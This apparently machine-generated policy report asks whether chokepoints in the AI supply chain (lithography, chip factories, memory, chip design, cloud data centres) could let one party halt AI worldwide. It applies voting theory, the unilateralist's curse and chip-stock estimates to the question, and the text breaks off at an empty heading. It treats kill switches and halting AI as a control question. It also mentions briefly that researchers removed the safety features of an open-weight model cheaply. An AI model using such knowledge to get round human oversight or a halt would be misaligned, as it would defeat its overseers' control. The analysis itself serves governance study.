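# Chokepoints that could let one cautious party halt AI systems everywhere

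## What a chokepoint is and what halting AI everywhere would mean

Companies in several countries build and run artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and no single authority has power over all of them. If one developer or government stops, the others can carry on, so halting AI everywhere requires even the least willing party to stop. Researchers in AI policy have asked whether chokepoints could change this. A chokepoint is a point in the supply or operation of AI that many users depend on, that few parties control and that is hard to replace. In principle, the party holding one could stop AI for everyone, including those who would prefer to continue.

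AI developers themselves say that pausing alone would accomplish little. Anthropic, the US company that makes the Claude models, used to promise that it would bring the risk from its own models down to an acceptable level whatever other developers did. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) drops that promise, on the ground that if one developer paused while others pressed on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". In a June 2026 post, which the newspaper Dawn covered, the company added that one lab could pause at once but would accomplish little beyond changing "who the front-runner is". This argument obviously suits a company that wants to keep building. But Barnett (2026), who argues in *The Closing Window* for keeping the option of restraint open, likewise holds that a country that slows down alone risks falling behind its rivals. When a podcast host asked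 US Vice President JD Vance whether the government could step in against an out-of-control AI, he replied, as Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) relates, "I don't know", because China might not pause if the United States did.

Under this weakest-link rule, AI stops only if every actor stops, so the least cautious actor decides. The reverse would be a single-veto rule, under which AI runs only if every veto holder allows it, so the most cautious holder decides. The Dutch company ASML might hold such a veto because it alone makes the machines that print the finest patterns on advanced chips. If ASML stopped selling them to anyone, chip factories could not buy them elsewhere, and AI developers in every country would eventually run short of new chips, though none of them had agreed to slow down.

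"Chokepoint" originally meant a narrow passage such as the Strait of Hormuz or the Suez Canal. Writers on trade and security later extended the word to technology, as the Wilson Center's *Chokepoints and the New Geography of Power* describes. Most of this literature is about countries that fear being cut off. *Technological Chokepoints* (Sim, Smith and Kakkad, 2026), written for the Tony Blair Institute, judges a country's exposure by how concentrated the supply is, whether substitutes exist, how much switching would cost and how long a replacement would take. The same questions apply to a halt, because the conditions that make a dependency dangerous for a buyer also make a supplier's refusal to sell effective.

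### The supply stack, layer by layer

AI rests on a chain of suppliers, usually called a stack, and at each layer somebody could refuse to serve the next.

The chain begins with chip-making machines. Factories print the most advanced chips with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, using equipment that only ASML makes. Developing this equipment took several decades and billions of dollars (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024, *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*). ASML could refuse to sell to a customer, and governments can also block a sale through export controls, which are legal restrictions on supplying goods, software or services to foreign countries or persons. US export controls on China cover ASML's EUV systems (Ansari, 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*).

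Chip factories buy these machines. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes the large majority of the world's most advanced AI chips, and it can decline an order. The handful of firms that supply high-bandwidth memory have similar power, because leading AI chips carry that memory in the same package.

The AI chips themselves come next. These are processors built for training and running large AI models, and they are mostly used in data centres. The US company Nvidia dominates their design. Other companies manufacture its chips, but Nvidia decides whom to sell them to. The US government can forbid a sale, though smugglers get some chips through.

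Data centres house the chips by the thousand and supply the power, cooling and networking they need. Most AI developers rent this capacity from cloud providers, chiefly Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud. Whoever physically possesses a chip can stop a user from using it, most simply by disconnecting the network or the power. Leaving a provider is also difficult, and Sim and colleagues report that fewer than 1 per cent of British cloud customers switch each year. A cloud company cannot cut off a developer or an army that owns its data centre.

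The model itself is a large file of numbers called weights. With a hosted model, the developer keeps the weights and users reach the model over the internet, so the developer can refuse anyone. Chhabra (2025) told the US Senate's foreign relations committee that Anthropic had begun refusing companies anywhere in the world whose majority owners have their headquarters in restricted regions such as China. Two Claude models went offline worldwide in June 2026. If the developer instead publishes the weights, as with an open-weight model, anyone with suitable hardware can run a copy, and nobody can take those copies back.

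Users are at the end of the chain and can refuse only for themselves. They can also switch suppliers, and intermediary services let a business swap one model for another through a single interface. If a developer withdraws its model, its customers may simply move to a competitor.

Few parties control the upper layers, but a refusal there takes a long time to affect users. A refusal in the lower layers takes effect immediately, but far more parties would have to take part.

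### Three things that could halt

Halting AI can mean stopping the supply of new chips, the training of new models or the running of existing ones. Proposals often combine more than one of these. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction (2025)*, for instance, defines a "Halt" as a global moratorium on both developing and deploying the most advanced AI, and an "Off Switch" as the technical, legal and institutional means of imposing one on demand. It is better to judge chokepoints against each kind of halt separately, because a chokepoint that achieves one may have no effect on the others.

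In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) describe a worldwide moratorium on producing new chips, which they think one state might impose alone as a last resort. They cite projections that the world's stock of AI computing power would grow tenfold in two years and a hundredfold by 2030. If those are right, an early moratorium would prevent the production of most of the hardware expected in the following years, and they think this might delay dangerous AI by decades. Owners of chips already in data centres could still use them to train new models and run old ones.

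That remaining stock could also train more capable AI each year. Barnett collects estimates that better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given level of ability by a factor of 3 to 60 annually. At the low end, a training run that takes 27,000 chips today would take 1,000 in three years. But the estimates come from a period when the number of chips was growing, and Sastry and colleagues point out that plentiful hardware arguably helps improve algorithms, because researchers use it for experiments. A freeze might therefore slow the improvement, by an amount that can't be determined from these estimates.

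Stopping training differs from stopping models that are already running, because training the most advanced models may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, by Barnett's figures, whereas a few chips are enough to run a finished one. An authority that could shut or supervise the largest data centres could therefore prevent big training runs and leave existing models in service, which Barnett recommends so long as those models are not catastrophically dangerous. But the boundary between training and running is not sharp. Developers can get more out of a finished model by letting it reason longer or make many attempts, and *Beyond Training (2026)* notes that this sometimes takes about as much computing power as a small training run. Adjusting a finished model can also be cheap. Researchers removed the safety features of Meta's open-weight Llama 2 Chat with one chip and $200. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025),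 in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, warn that newer methods spread a training run over several sites, which makes it harder to detect and shut down.

Running existing models is the hardest activity to stop completely. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) says "there's no single plug to pull." Serving a popular model to the public takes thousands of chips in specialised data centres, so the large cloud providers could end most everyday use by refusing to run such models. But running a single copy takes far less hardware. The weights of the leading open models come to about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard disk, and Barnett calls verifying that every copy of a model is gone an unsolved problem.

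### The case for governing AI through compute

Most of the chokepoints in the stack are places where somebody controls compute, the processing power used to train or run a model. The usual argument that compute is the best means of controlling AI comes from Sastry and colleagues, who credit a 2018 work by T. Hwang with drawing early attention to it. They compare compute with a model's other inputs: data, algorithms and human talent.

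The paper argues that compute is detectable. A cluster of 20,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips draws more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling, and sits in an industrial building that needs permits and a power connection. Compute is also excludable, since a chip is a physical object and two people cannot use the same processing time. A published algorithm has neither property, and the US government failed when it tried to restrict the RSA encryption method in the 1970s. Compute is quantifiable because inspectors can count chips and look up how many operations each performs per second. The paper also cites the concentrated supply chain. It grades each input as follows, with the finished model for comparison.

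| | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Talent | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectability | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Excludability | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Quantifiability | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Supply chain concentration | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

The grades are expert judgements, and practice lags behind some of them. Compute may be easy to measure, but Ansari finds that the European Union, the United States and Britain have all relied on developers' self-reported figures, and that none has an independent technical means of checking them.

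The last column of the table matters more for a halt. A trained model scores low on detectability, and Sastry and colleagues accept that regulators could not reliably find every place where a model runs. They conclude that regulators should act earlier, during development. They also advise leaving small-scale and consumer hardware out of any controls, to protect privacy and limit abuses of power. Their proposal is to supervise industrial-scale computing and does not include a plan for switching off all AI.

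The same paper considers the objection that falling costs will make compute a less effective means of control every year. It replies that, as long as more compute yields better models, the best ones will still come from a few large developers whom governments can regulate. This works for a government that wants to monitor the leading developers, but it helps much less if the aim is to keep everyone below a fixed level of danger, because that level gets cheaper to reach whatever the leaders do.

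### Four tests for a chokepoint

Coverage is how much of the world's AI would stop, and which of the three halts the chokepoint would cause. Speed is how soon that would happen. Chokepoints are often strong on one and weak on the other. OpenAI, for example, now has responders pause a suspicious AI agent's activity unless they can identify a false alarm within 30 minutes, according to Axios. That is quick, but it reaches only OpenAI's own systems. ASML's refusal in the earlier example would affect nearly every maker of advanced chips, but it would not stop any model already running.

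Durability is how long the halt would last before substitutes appeared. New chip-making processes have taken decades to mature, which suggests that a halt imposed at the top of the stack would last longer. But a refusal would also give others a strong reason to start building a substitute, and some analysts already think that factories could make high-end chips without EUV machines, though much less efficiently.

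The remaining test is whether the holder, meaning the company, government or body that could order the halt, would do so. The single-veto rule gives the decision to the most cautious *holder*, who may not be very cautious, since making lithography machines or renting out servers doesn't select for caution. A chokepoint could be wide, fast and lasting and still be useless for a halt if its holder wants AI to continue. Sastry and colleagues note that cloud companies have a profit motive to grant too much access, and would rather see public rules decide who gets cut off. Governments have their own motives. In a 2026 essay, Anthropic credits US export controls with defending democracies' lead over China in compute. A government that uses chips to stay ahead in AI is unlikely to use them to stop it, particularly when its vice president doubts that a rival would stop too.

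No single government controls the whole AI supply chain. The Oxford Internet Institute notes that the United States depends on Taiwanese chips and Dutch lithography. China has roughly 90 per cent of the world's capacity for refining rare earth minerals, which AI chips and data centres require. It has already restricted exports of these minerals, which the online journal Just Security sees as a sign that it is willing to exploit such chokepoints. Several parties may therefore each have something like a veto over part of the supply. Any of them could use it for trade or military advantage and cause a false halt, stopping AI that should have continued. They could also all fail to act in a real emergency, which would be a missed halt.

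## Decision theory: what happens when any one party can stop everyone

When several parties can each stop AI systems, the way their decisions combine partly determines how often they do so needlessly and how often they all miss a real danger. Economists and philosophers have studied this problem for decades, mostly in other areas, such as auctions, property rights and climate engineering.

### Weakest-link and best-shot goods

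In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer introduced two terms for goods that a community shares. With a weakest-link good, everyone receives the smallest amount any member contributes. If each family along a river maintains one stretch of the flood wall, the lowest stretch determines how safe they all are. *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1985) gives the formula X = min(xᵢ), where xᵢ is what member i contributes and X is what everyone gets. With a best-shot good, everyone receives the largest contribution, so X = max(xᵢ). If several laboratories look for a vaccine and share the results, the most successful one protects everybody.

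Without a chokepoint, stopping AI is a weakest-link good, so the world gets only as much restraint as the least restrained party shows. If any one of several holders could close a chokepoint on which all AI depends, stopping would be a best-shot good, because the most cautious holder's restraint would apply to everyone. This change from the weakest-link rule to the single-veto rule is complete only if the chokepoint covers all AI. Hirshleifer also described intermediate cases, in which every contribution counts but the smaller ones count for more.

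The change also alters each party's incentives. With a weakest-link good, nobody gains by contributing more than the lowest contributor, so the party that wants least sets the level for all. Even players who would all prefer a high level often fail to reach it. *Smart contracts and reaction-function games* (Gudmundsson and Hougaard, 2026) cites a long series of experiments with this result, and explains that a player who expects even one other to give the minimum has reason to do the same. The paper proposes that each player make a binding promise to match the lowest contribution among the others. An AI developer could make that promise without risking being the only one to pause, but the promise would have to bind its rivals too, which is the hard part of any treaty between states.

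Best-shot goods have a different weakness, which is that people may leave the effort to others. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, predicted that this would happen most often with best-shot goods and least often with weakest-link goods, and their experiments strongly confirmed it. Closing a chokepoint would cost its holder sales and might bring retaliation. If a lithography company, a chip factory and a cloud provider could each halt AI without the others' agreement, all three might wait for one of the others to do it.

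### The unilateralist's curse and its mirror case

Holders who ignored their own costs and cared only about the common good would tend to make the opposite mistake. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) explains why, using an example in which twenty countries could each cool the planet by spraying sulphate particles into the air. Nineteen decide against it, but one judges that the benefits exceed the costs and goes ahead, cooling the climate for everyone.

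In their model, N agents consider an initiative whose true value is V. Each sees only V plus its own random error, and acts if the sum is positive. When V is negative, the chance that a given agent wrongly acts is p = 1 − F(−V), where F is the cumulative distribution of the errors. The chance that at least one of them acts is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ, which approaches 1 as N grows. If V is −1 and the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, the chance is about 50 per cent with only four agents.

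Every agent in this model is unselfish and makes unbiased estimates, but problems arise because the most extreme estimate decides the outcome. As the number of independent estimates grows, the highest one gets further from the truth, even though their average gets closer to it. Auctions have the same problem, known as the winner's curse, because the bidder who most overestimates an item's worth tends to win and overpay.

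A veto is the mirror case, in which an initiative needs everyone and any one agent can block it. In a Norse myth that Bostrom and colleagues retell, the dead god Baldr may return if every thing in the world weeps for him, but a single giantess refuses and he stays in the underworld. Each of the five permanent members of the United Nations Security Council has a similar power over its resolutions. The model is the same with the sign reversed, so the lowest estimate of an initiative's value decides whether it goes ahead, and the group abandons too many good initiatives. A group of well-meaning veto holders would therefore halt AI more often than it should.

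Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, concludes that when any of many actors could block a project, each should raise its estimate of the project's benefit. A veto changes the outcome only if every other actor wants to continue. Each actor should therefore use its veto only if it would still want to stop the project after learning that all the others wanted to continue.

Bostrom and colleagues calculate this correction for agents who can each launch an initiative, assuming that true values also follow a normal distribution around zero with a standard deviation of 1. With two agents, each should act only if its estimate exceeds 0.54, and with four only if it exceeds 1. By symmetry, each of four veto holders should stop AI only if it estimates the value of continuing to be below −1. Bostrom and colleagues doubt that people could do such calculations in practice, since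 they can seldom put a single number on the value of a real decision. Their simpler suggestions include pooling information, holding a majority vote and deferring to existing laws. Letting one member decide would also remove the curse, even if that member were chosen by an arbitrary trait such as height, because only one estimate would count.

### A worked example with five parties

Suppose five parties must decide whether an AI system keeps running. Continuing is worth +1 if the system is safe and −1 if it is dangerous. Each party estimates this value with an independent normal error whose standard deviation is 1, and votes to stop if its estimate is below zero. Each party then has a 15.9 per cent chance of being wrong, whether the system is safe or dangerous.

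Under a single veto, a safe system keeps running only if all five parties judge it correctly, which has a probability of 0.841⁵, or 42 per cent. The group therefore halts a safe system 58 per cent of the time. A dangerous system keeps running only if all five are wrong, which happens about once in 10,000 cases. Under the weakest-link rule, where all five must vote to stop, the group halts a safe system about once in 10,000 cases and leaves a dangerous one running 58 per cent of the time. Under a majority vote, each error occurs 3.1 per cent of the time.

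| Votes needed to stop | False halts (safe system) | Missed halts (dangerous system) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 (single veto) | 58% | 0.01% |
| 2 of 5 | 18% | 0.3% |
| 3 of 5 (majority) | 3.1% | 3.1% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.3% | 18% |
| 5 of 5 (weakest-link rule) | 0.01% | 58% |

Which rule is better depends on how likely danger is and how much harm each kind of error does. Let D be the probability of danger times the harm from a missed halt, and S the probability of safety times the harm from a false halt. The expected loss is 0.578S + 0.0001D under the single veto and 0.031S + 0.031D under majority vote, so the single veto does better when D is more than about 18 times S. If danger and safety are equally likely, a missed halt must be more than about 18 times as harmful as a false one for the single veto to do better. If the chance of danger is 1 per cent, it must be roughly 1,800 times as harmful.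 Someone who expects a missed halt to end in human extinction will think that ratio is easily met, but someone who expects a failure that people could repair may disagree.

But a group that finds majority voting too lax can choose a rule between that and a single veto. Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, studied committees in which k of n members must approve a project. Raising k lets through fewer bad projects and rejects more good ones. Majority rule is best when members are equally prone to both errors and the stakes on the two sides are even. Under their condition for requiring unanimous approval, a single veto is the best of these rules for the five parties here only when D exceeds about 149 times S. When D is between about 5 and 149 times S, it is better to require two votes to stop, even though a single veto already beats majority voting above about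 18 times. Requiring two votes still misses only 0.3 per cent of dangerous systems, and it cuts false halts from 58 per cent under a single veto to 18 per cent.

The case for letting the most cautious party decide is stronger if the parties differ in what they want and not only in what they believe. In *A Voting Architecture for the Governance of Free-Driver Externalities*, Weitzman (2015) models countries that each prefer a different amount of climate engineering, which is so cheap that the country wanting the most could impose its choice on the rest. In his model, the best voting threshold depends on the ratio of the harm from too much engineering to the harm from too little. If too much does three times the harm, any increase should need a three-quarters majority, and a quarter of the votes should be enough for a reduction. With five equal voters, the same formula lets the most cautious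 one decide the amount once the ratio passes 4 to 1.

The figures of 4 and 149 differ because a lone dissenting vote means something different in each case. In Weitzman's model, the outvoted country suffers a loss that counts in the total. In the five-party example, everyone wants the same thing, so a lone vote to stop is probably a mistake. Real disputes about AI involve both conflicting interests and uncertain facts, so neither figure would apply to them as it stands. Weitzman also assumed that every country weighs the two costs in the same ratio, and he described his own voting proposal as almost surely naive.

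With one holder, the false-halt rate in the example is that holder's own error rate, 16 per cent. It rises to 82 per cent with ten holders and 97 per cent with twenty. A monopolist such as ASML is not subject to the curse by itself, because there is only one estimate. But the AI supply chain has several concentrated layers, and each additional holder that can stop AI alone increases the risk of a false halt.

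Armstrong's correction would reduce that risk. If the five parties used a veto only when their estimates fell below −1, false halts would drop from 58 to 11 per cent and missed halts would rise to 3 per cent. A majority vote of uncorrected estimates would still do better, since it misses about as many dangers and causes fewer false halts. The correction also depends on every party applying it.

### Shared mistakes and irreversible harm

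The holders' errors would probably not be independent, because they would read the same safety tests and consult many of the same experts. If their errors were identical, five parties would judge no better than one, and every voting rule would give 16 per cent false halts and 16 per cent missed halts. With a correlation of 0.5 between any two parties' errors, the single veto gives 41 per cent false halts and 1.5 per cent missed halts, while majority voting gives about 11 per cent of each. The single veto misses more dangers than it would if errors were independent, but it compares better with majority voting because the majority becomes so much less reliable. The break-even ratio of D to S falls from 18 to about 3.4.

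Poorer judgement has a similar effect. If the standard deviation of each party's error doubles to 2, the single veto halts 84 per cent of safe systems, a majority errs 17 per cent of the time in each direction, and the break-even ratio falls to about 4. Armstrong expects especially wide disagreement about rare disasters, because there is little data and people must rely on competing models. Armstrong also argues that existing institutions limit the curse in most of life. For example, a chemist can safely send a doubtful drug molecule on for further testing, because many later stages check for side effects. According to Armstrong, the curse matters most for extreme risks, poorly regulated fields and new technologies, and future AI belongs to all three groups.

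Bostrom and colleagues note that the unilateralist's curse is worse for irreversible actions, although reversible ones can still waste resources or lead to a tug-of-war. If a missed halt allowed a catastrophe, or let a developer publish the weights of a dangerous model, nobody could undo the result. Holders can in principle lift a false halt, so it may cause only a delay. This asymmetry favours giving more weight to cautious votes.

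However, the length of the delay depends on the rule for restarting. Under a single veto, the system can restart only when every holder agrees, so one mistaken holder can keep it off indefinitely. Some of the harm from a long false halt would also be irreversible, for instance if it delayed a medical treatment that patients needed. Real outages give some evidence of how large the harm would be.

### When holders charge for consent

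Several vetoes can also suppress a useful activity even when nobody thinks it dangerous, because each holder can demand payment for its consent. Economists call this hold-up. The legal scholar Michael Heller described a kind of property that invites it in *The Tragedy of the Anticommons* (1998). In an anticommons, several owners can each exclude others from a resource and none has an effective right to use it, so the resource tends to go unused. In a commons, such as a fishery, many people may use the resource and nobody can keep the others out, so users deplete it.

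Heller's main example was Moscow in the 1990s, where shops stood empty while street kiosks in front of them were full of goods. He argued that would-be tenants needed consent from too many rights holders. *Reevaluating the Evidence for Anticommons* disputes this explanation, arguing that kiosks and informal trade are common across poor countries, and attributes the Russian case to scarce credit and weak institutions. This objection is to Heller's account of Moscow and does not refute the theory.

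In *Symmetric Tragedies*, Buchanan and Yoon (2000) worked out the theory using the example of a village car park. Drivers need a green ticket from one owner and a red ticket from another, and each owner sets a price independently. Suppose demand is linear, so that the number of cars Q and the total price P satisfy P = a − bQ. If parking were free, a/b cars would come.

The green owner takes the red owner's price P₂ as given and maximises income, P₁(a − P₁ − P₂)/b, by charging P₁ = (a − P₂)/2. The red owner reasons the same way, so both charge a/3. Drivers pay 2a/3 in total, and a third as many cars come as when parking was free. With n owners, each charges a/(n + 1) and use falls to 1/(n + 1) of the free level, which is a half for one owner and a sixth for five.

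The owners lose as well. Each one who raises a price ignores the income the others lose when drivers stay away, and five separate owners together earn 44 per cent less than a single owner would. They would all gain by agreeing on a joint price if they could trust one another to keep to it. Buchanan and Yoon open their paper with Adam Smith's remark that the Danube was much less useful to Bavaria, Austria and Hungary than it would have been if one of them had owned its whole course.

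For a halt, it matters which uses disappear, though someone who just wants less AI might welcome a fall to a sixth either way. High prices drive out the users willing to pay least, who are not necessarily the dangerous ones. A hospital with a small budget might give up its AI system while a rich developer paid every holder and kept training. So hold-up could produce many false halts without preventing the missed halt that a cautious party fears most.

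Some veto holders may also be unwilling to sell their consent. Buchanan and Yoon note that officials who issue permits may have no interest in income and may need a valid reason to refuse, and that a zealot may not respond to any offer of money. A single-veto rule would need a holder of roughly that kind, because a developer with enough money could buy consent from any holder willing to sell it. But if such a holder is wrong to call a halt, the other parties cannot pay it to lift the halt.

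### The objection that lone actors have often been right

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that people already face strong pressure to conform, and that a general principle against acting alone would slow progress further. It lists Harriet Tubman, who led people out of slavery, and Ignaz Semmelweis, the doctor who urged colleagues to wash their hands. Both acted against the wishes of almost everyone around them and are now widely admired. In *The Unilateralist's Curse* (2013), a longer draft of the 2016 paper, Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas had conceded the embarrassing point that their principle seemed to imply Galileo should have obeyed the Church.

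Bostrom and colleagues offer several replies. People may remember the lone actors who succeeded and forget the larger number who failed, such as the landowner who released rabbits in Australia. The curse may also have done some good by offsetting an excessive respect for authority. In that case, removing only the curse would help where that respect has since faded but could make matters worse elsewhere. Humanity may also have been lucky. Thousands of gambles on science are weaker evidence than their number suggests if they all depended on whether new knowledge is good for people, because they then amounted to a single bet that happened to succeed.

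Commenters on the LessWrong post disagreed about whether the past is still a guide. One said that acting alone is good but can suddenly stop being good, because new inventions could now cause permanent disaster. Another answered that people in every age could have made the same claim. A third proposed a compromise in which people think independently but combine their views before acting.

In most of these historical cases, people did something new that any one opponent could have stopped under a single-veto rule. To that extent, the objection counts against giving everyone a veto. But a lone refusal can also be valuable. The same post names Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 judged a warning of American missiles to be false and did not report an attack. Bostrom and colleagues also describe a cartel of mafia bosses that any boss can destroy by leaving, and society is better off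 if they leave readily. If the companies and governments that control AI all shared an interest in imposing a risk on other people, a single one with a veto could protect everyone else.

This raises the question of who should vote. Bostrom and colleagues point out that limiting a vote to those able to act may exclude most of the people the decision affects. It can also skew the result, because people who thought a project was bad may never have acquired the means to carry it out. Chokepoint holders got their position by succeeding at making machines or running data centres, so even a majority vote among them would represent only a small and unusual group.

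### Biased holders and missing switches

The five-party example assumes that a vote to stop the system will stop it. Trade data and engineering tests can show whether any company or government has that power and whether the effect would last, but probability theory can't. If a holder's refusal leaves half of the world's AI running, even a correct and timely veto achieves only part of the halt, and the error rates above do not count that shortfall.

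The example also assumes that each holder is as likely to be too pessimistic as too optimistic. But a company that earns money from AI has reason to judge it favourably. If all five holders overestimated the value of continuing by 2, or two standard deviations of their random error, then under a single veto they would halt fewer than 1 per cent of safe systems but let 42 per cent of dangerous ones run, compared with 0.01 per cent without the bias. A government that wanted to hurt a rival's industry might be biased towards stopping, and one such holder could cause a false halt however sensible the others were. Decision theory can be used to calculate the effects of a bias once it has been measured, but the size and direction of a real holder's bias can be estimated only from that holder's interests and past conduct.

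## Production and trade data: what cutting off chips would stop

A chip supplier could stop more AI by refusing to sell if it has a larger share of the market and its customers already own fewer chips.

### Who could refuse alone

ASML has a monopoly on EUV machines, so either ASML or the Dutch government could stop sales on its own. China is unlikely to break this monopoly soon. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, doubts that China will produce its own advanced lithography machines before 2030. If sales stopped, factories could still make chips at about the present rate with the machines they own. Withholding maintenance and spare parts would have more effect, because advanced tools that lost this service would risk degrading and eventually failing, according to Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*.

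TSMC could cause a shortage much faster. Capital Brief's *ASML and TMSC will remotely disable chip machines if China invades Taiwan* reported that Taiwan made around 90 per cent of the world's most advanced chips in 2024. Engineers label each generation of chip-making in nanometres, and a smaller number means more transistors fit on a chip. Rhodium Group calculates that TSMC's capacity below 7 nanometres is more than 11 times the 7-nanometre capacity of Huawei and SMIC, the leading Chinese chip designer and chip factory. Samsung also makes the newest generations of chips, but it could not soon replace a supplier of TSMC's size.

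High-bandwidth memory comes from three companies. SK Hynix and Samsung, both South Korean, have roughly 85 per cent of the market, and the US company Micron has the rest. Any one of them could cause a shortage, but a complete stop would take all three, or the South Korean and US governments acting together.

Nvidia leads in chip design but has growing rivals. Epoch AI estimates that in 2026 it will ship 5.9 million AI chips, with as much computing power as 23 million H100s, a chip Nvidia released in 2022. This comparison uses the chips' peak operations per second on paper, so real performance may differ. Google designs its own chips, called TPUs, and its partner Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, these were equivalent to 2 million H100s, twice the previous quarter's total. If Nvidia alone stopped selling, Google could carry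 on, and other developers would have a strong reason to buy Google's chips.

A US order could end most current sales of AI chips without any other country's consent. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* attributes the large majority of the world's AI computing power to five chip designers, four of which (Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD) are American. The fifth is Huawei. However, the United States would need partners to keep substitutes off the market, because a foreign designer could place orders with TSMC or Samsung. It sometimes tries to compel those partners. The MATCH Act, a bill that Congress is considering for the year-end defence budget, would use US jurisdiction over foreign companies to stop Dutch and Japanese firms from servicing export-controlled machines in Chinese factories.

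China could interfere further up the supply chain. It is the leading refiner of 19 of 20 critical strategic materials, by Rhodium Group's count, and produces about 79 per cent of the world's germanium, which is used in the fibre-optic cables that data centres need in large quantities. In October 2025 it announced that anyone trading a magnet made abroad would need a Chinese licence if as little as 0.1 per cent of it was Chinese dysprosium or terbium. It then postponed the rule for a year as part of a trade truce. Rhodium Group thinks China may be unable to enforce such a rule at scale, though the threat alone could win concessions. New rare earth mines outside China take about eight years to open, so other countries could not quickly remove the threat.

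### How slowly a supply stop would reduce running AI

Suppose all these suppliers refused at once, and nobody received a new AI chip after the end of 2026. The effect on running AI depends on how many chips people already have (the stock), how many they add each year (the flow) and how long a chip lasts.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world's stock of AI chips at more than 15 million H100-equivalents in January 2026. A later estimate in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) counts 660,000 H100-equivalents as roughly 3 per cent of the stock, which implies about 22 million at the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the stock tripled during 2025 and that 2.7 times as much was added that year as in 2024. So about 14.7 million arrived in 2025, 5.4 million in 2024 and 1.9 million earlier. Sales have grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. At that rate, 2026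 would add about 37 million and bring the stock to 59 million, which is consistent with the separate estimate of 23 million from Nvidia alone.

AI chips generally last several years, though Epoch AI notes that the exact figure is controversial. The table gives the share of the end-2026 stock that would still be running if every chip failed after exactly three years, or exactly five.

| End of year | Chips last three years | Chips last five years |
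|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 90% | at least 97% |
| 2028 | 65% | 97% |
| 2029 | 0% | 88% |
| 2030 | 0% | 63% |
| 2031 | 0% | 0% |

A year into a complete supply stop, at least nine-tenths of the world's AI computing power would still be available. These percentages depend on growth rates and chip lifetimes, so they would be the same with a starting stock of 15 million chips. The sudden drop to zero is artificial, since real chips fail at different ages and owners who could not replace them would probably run them for longer. Capacity for AI agents might decline even more slowly at first. Epoch AI measured 4.6-fold growth in that capacity in a year, compared with 2.6-fold growth in raw computing power, so the newest chips provide an even larger share of agent capacity.

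A supply stop would affect growth much sooner. If sales again rose 2.5 times in 2027, they would add about 92 million H100-equivalents. A stop would leave the world with about 39 per cent of the computing power it would otherwise have had at the end of that year. This could prevent many of developers' larger planned training runs. To stop a dangerous model that was already running, somebody would have to switch off installed chips. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, five US companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025.

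### US export controls since 2022

The closest real trial of a supply stop is the US attempt to keep advanced chips from China. In October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted exports of all chips above certain performance levels, and a year later it tightened the rules. The United States has since also banned sales of high-bandwidth memory to China. Nvidia responded to the chip rules by designing the H20, a weaker chip it could still sell there. Chinese buyers imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s, about 220,000 H100-equivalents by Epoch AI's estimate.

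In April 2025 the Commerce Department required a licence for the H20 too, but in July it agreed to let sales resume. The research firm SemiAnalysis reported that Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, said the United States had to allow the sales to get China to restart shipments of key materials. This was a case of hold-up, in which China used its shipments of those materials to get the United States to give up its veto over H20 sales.

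China then restricted imports of the H20. The United States later licensed sales of the more powerful H200, but Li (2026), in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*, found in July that deliveries were still negligible because both governments were scrutinising them. Jeffrey Kessler, the US official in charge of export controls, pressed staff to approve H200 sales faster, three people told The Information for its article *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*.

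US policy turned towards restriction again in November 2026. Until then, Chinese companies had generally been free to rent restricted chips in other countries. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) describes a 132-page rule that limits sales to overseas data centres serving companies from countries under US arms embargoes, including China. The rule also requires licences for sales of advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the Commerce Department sees an unusually high risk that buyers will pass chips on. It took effect on 19 November, and providers have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence or cut off access. The research firm SemiAnalysis has already counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that companies delayed or cancelled, according to *SemiAnalysis* (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026). The firm expects that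 Chinese developers may train models at home and run them overseas.

The controls have coincided with a wide gap in computing power. According to Epoch AI's analysis of customs records, 72 per cent of the world's new AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China, including the chips China makes for itself. US companies spent five times as much on data centres as Chinese ones in 2022 and 2023, and ten times as much in 2025. The controls do not explain the whole gap, since US companies also had more money and more customers. But Chinese developers often name the shortage of computing power as a main obstacle.

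The controls, however, covered too few buyers to test whether cutting off chips could halt AI everywhere. Demand for AI chips exceeds supply, so most of the chips that Nvidia could not sell in China probably went to buyers elsewhere. The world's stock of chips kept growing. A halt would require suppliers to refuse their best customers too, which neither the US government nor Nvidia has tried.

### What Chinese companies built instead

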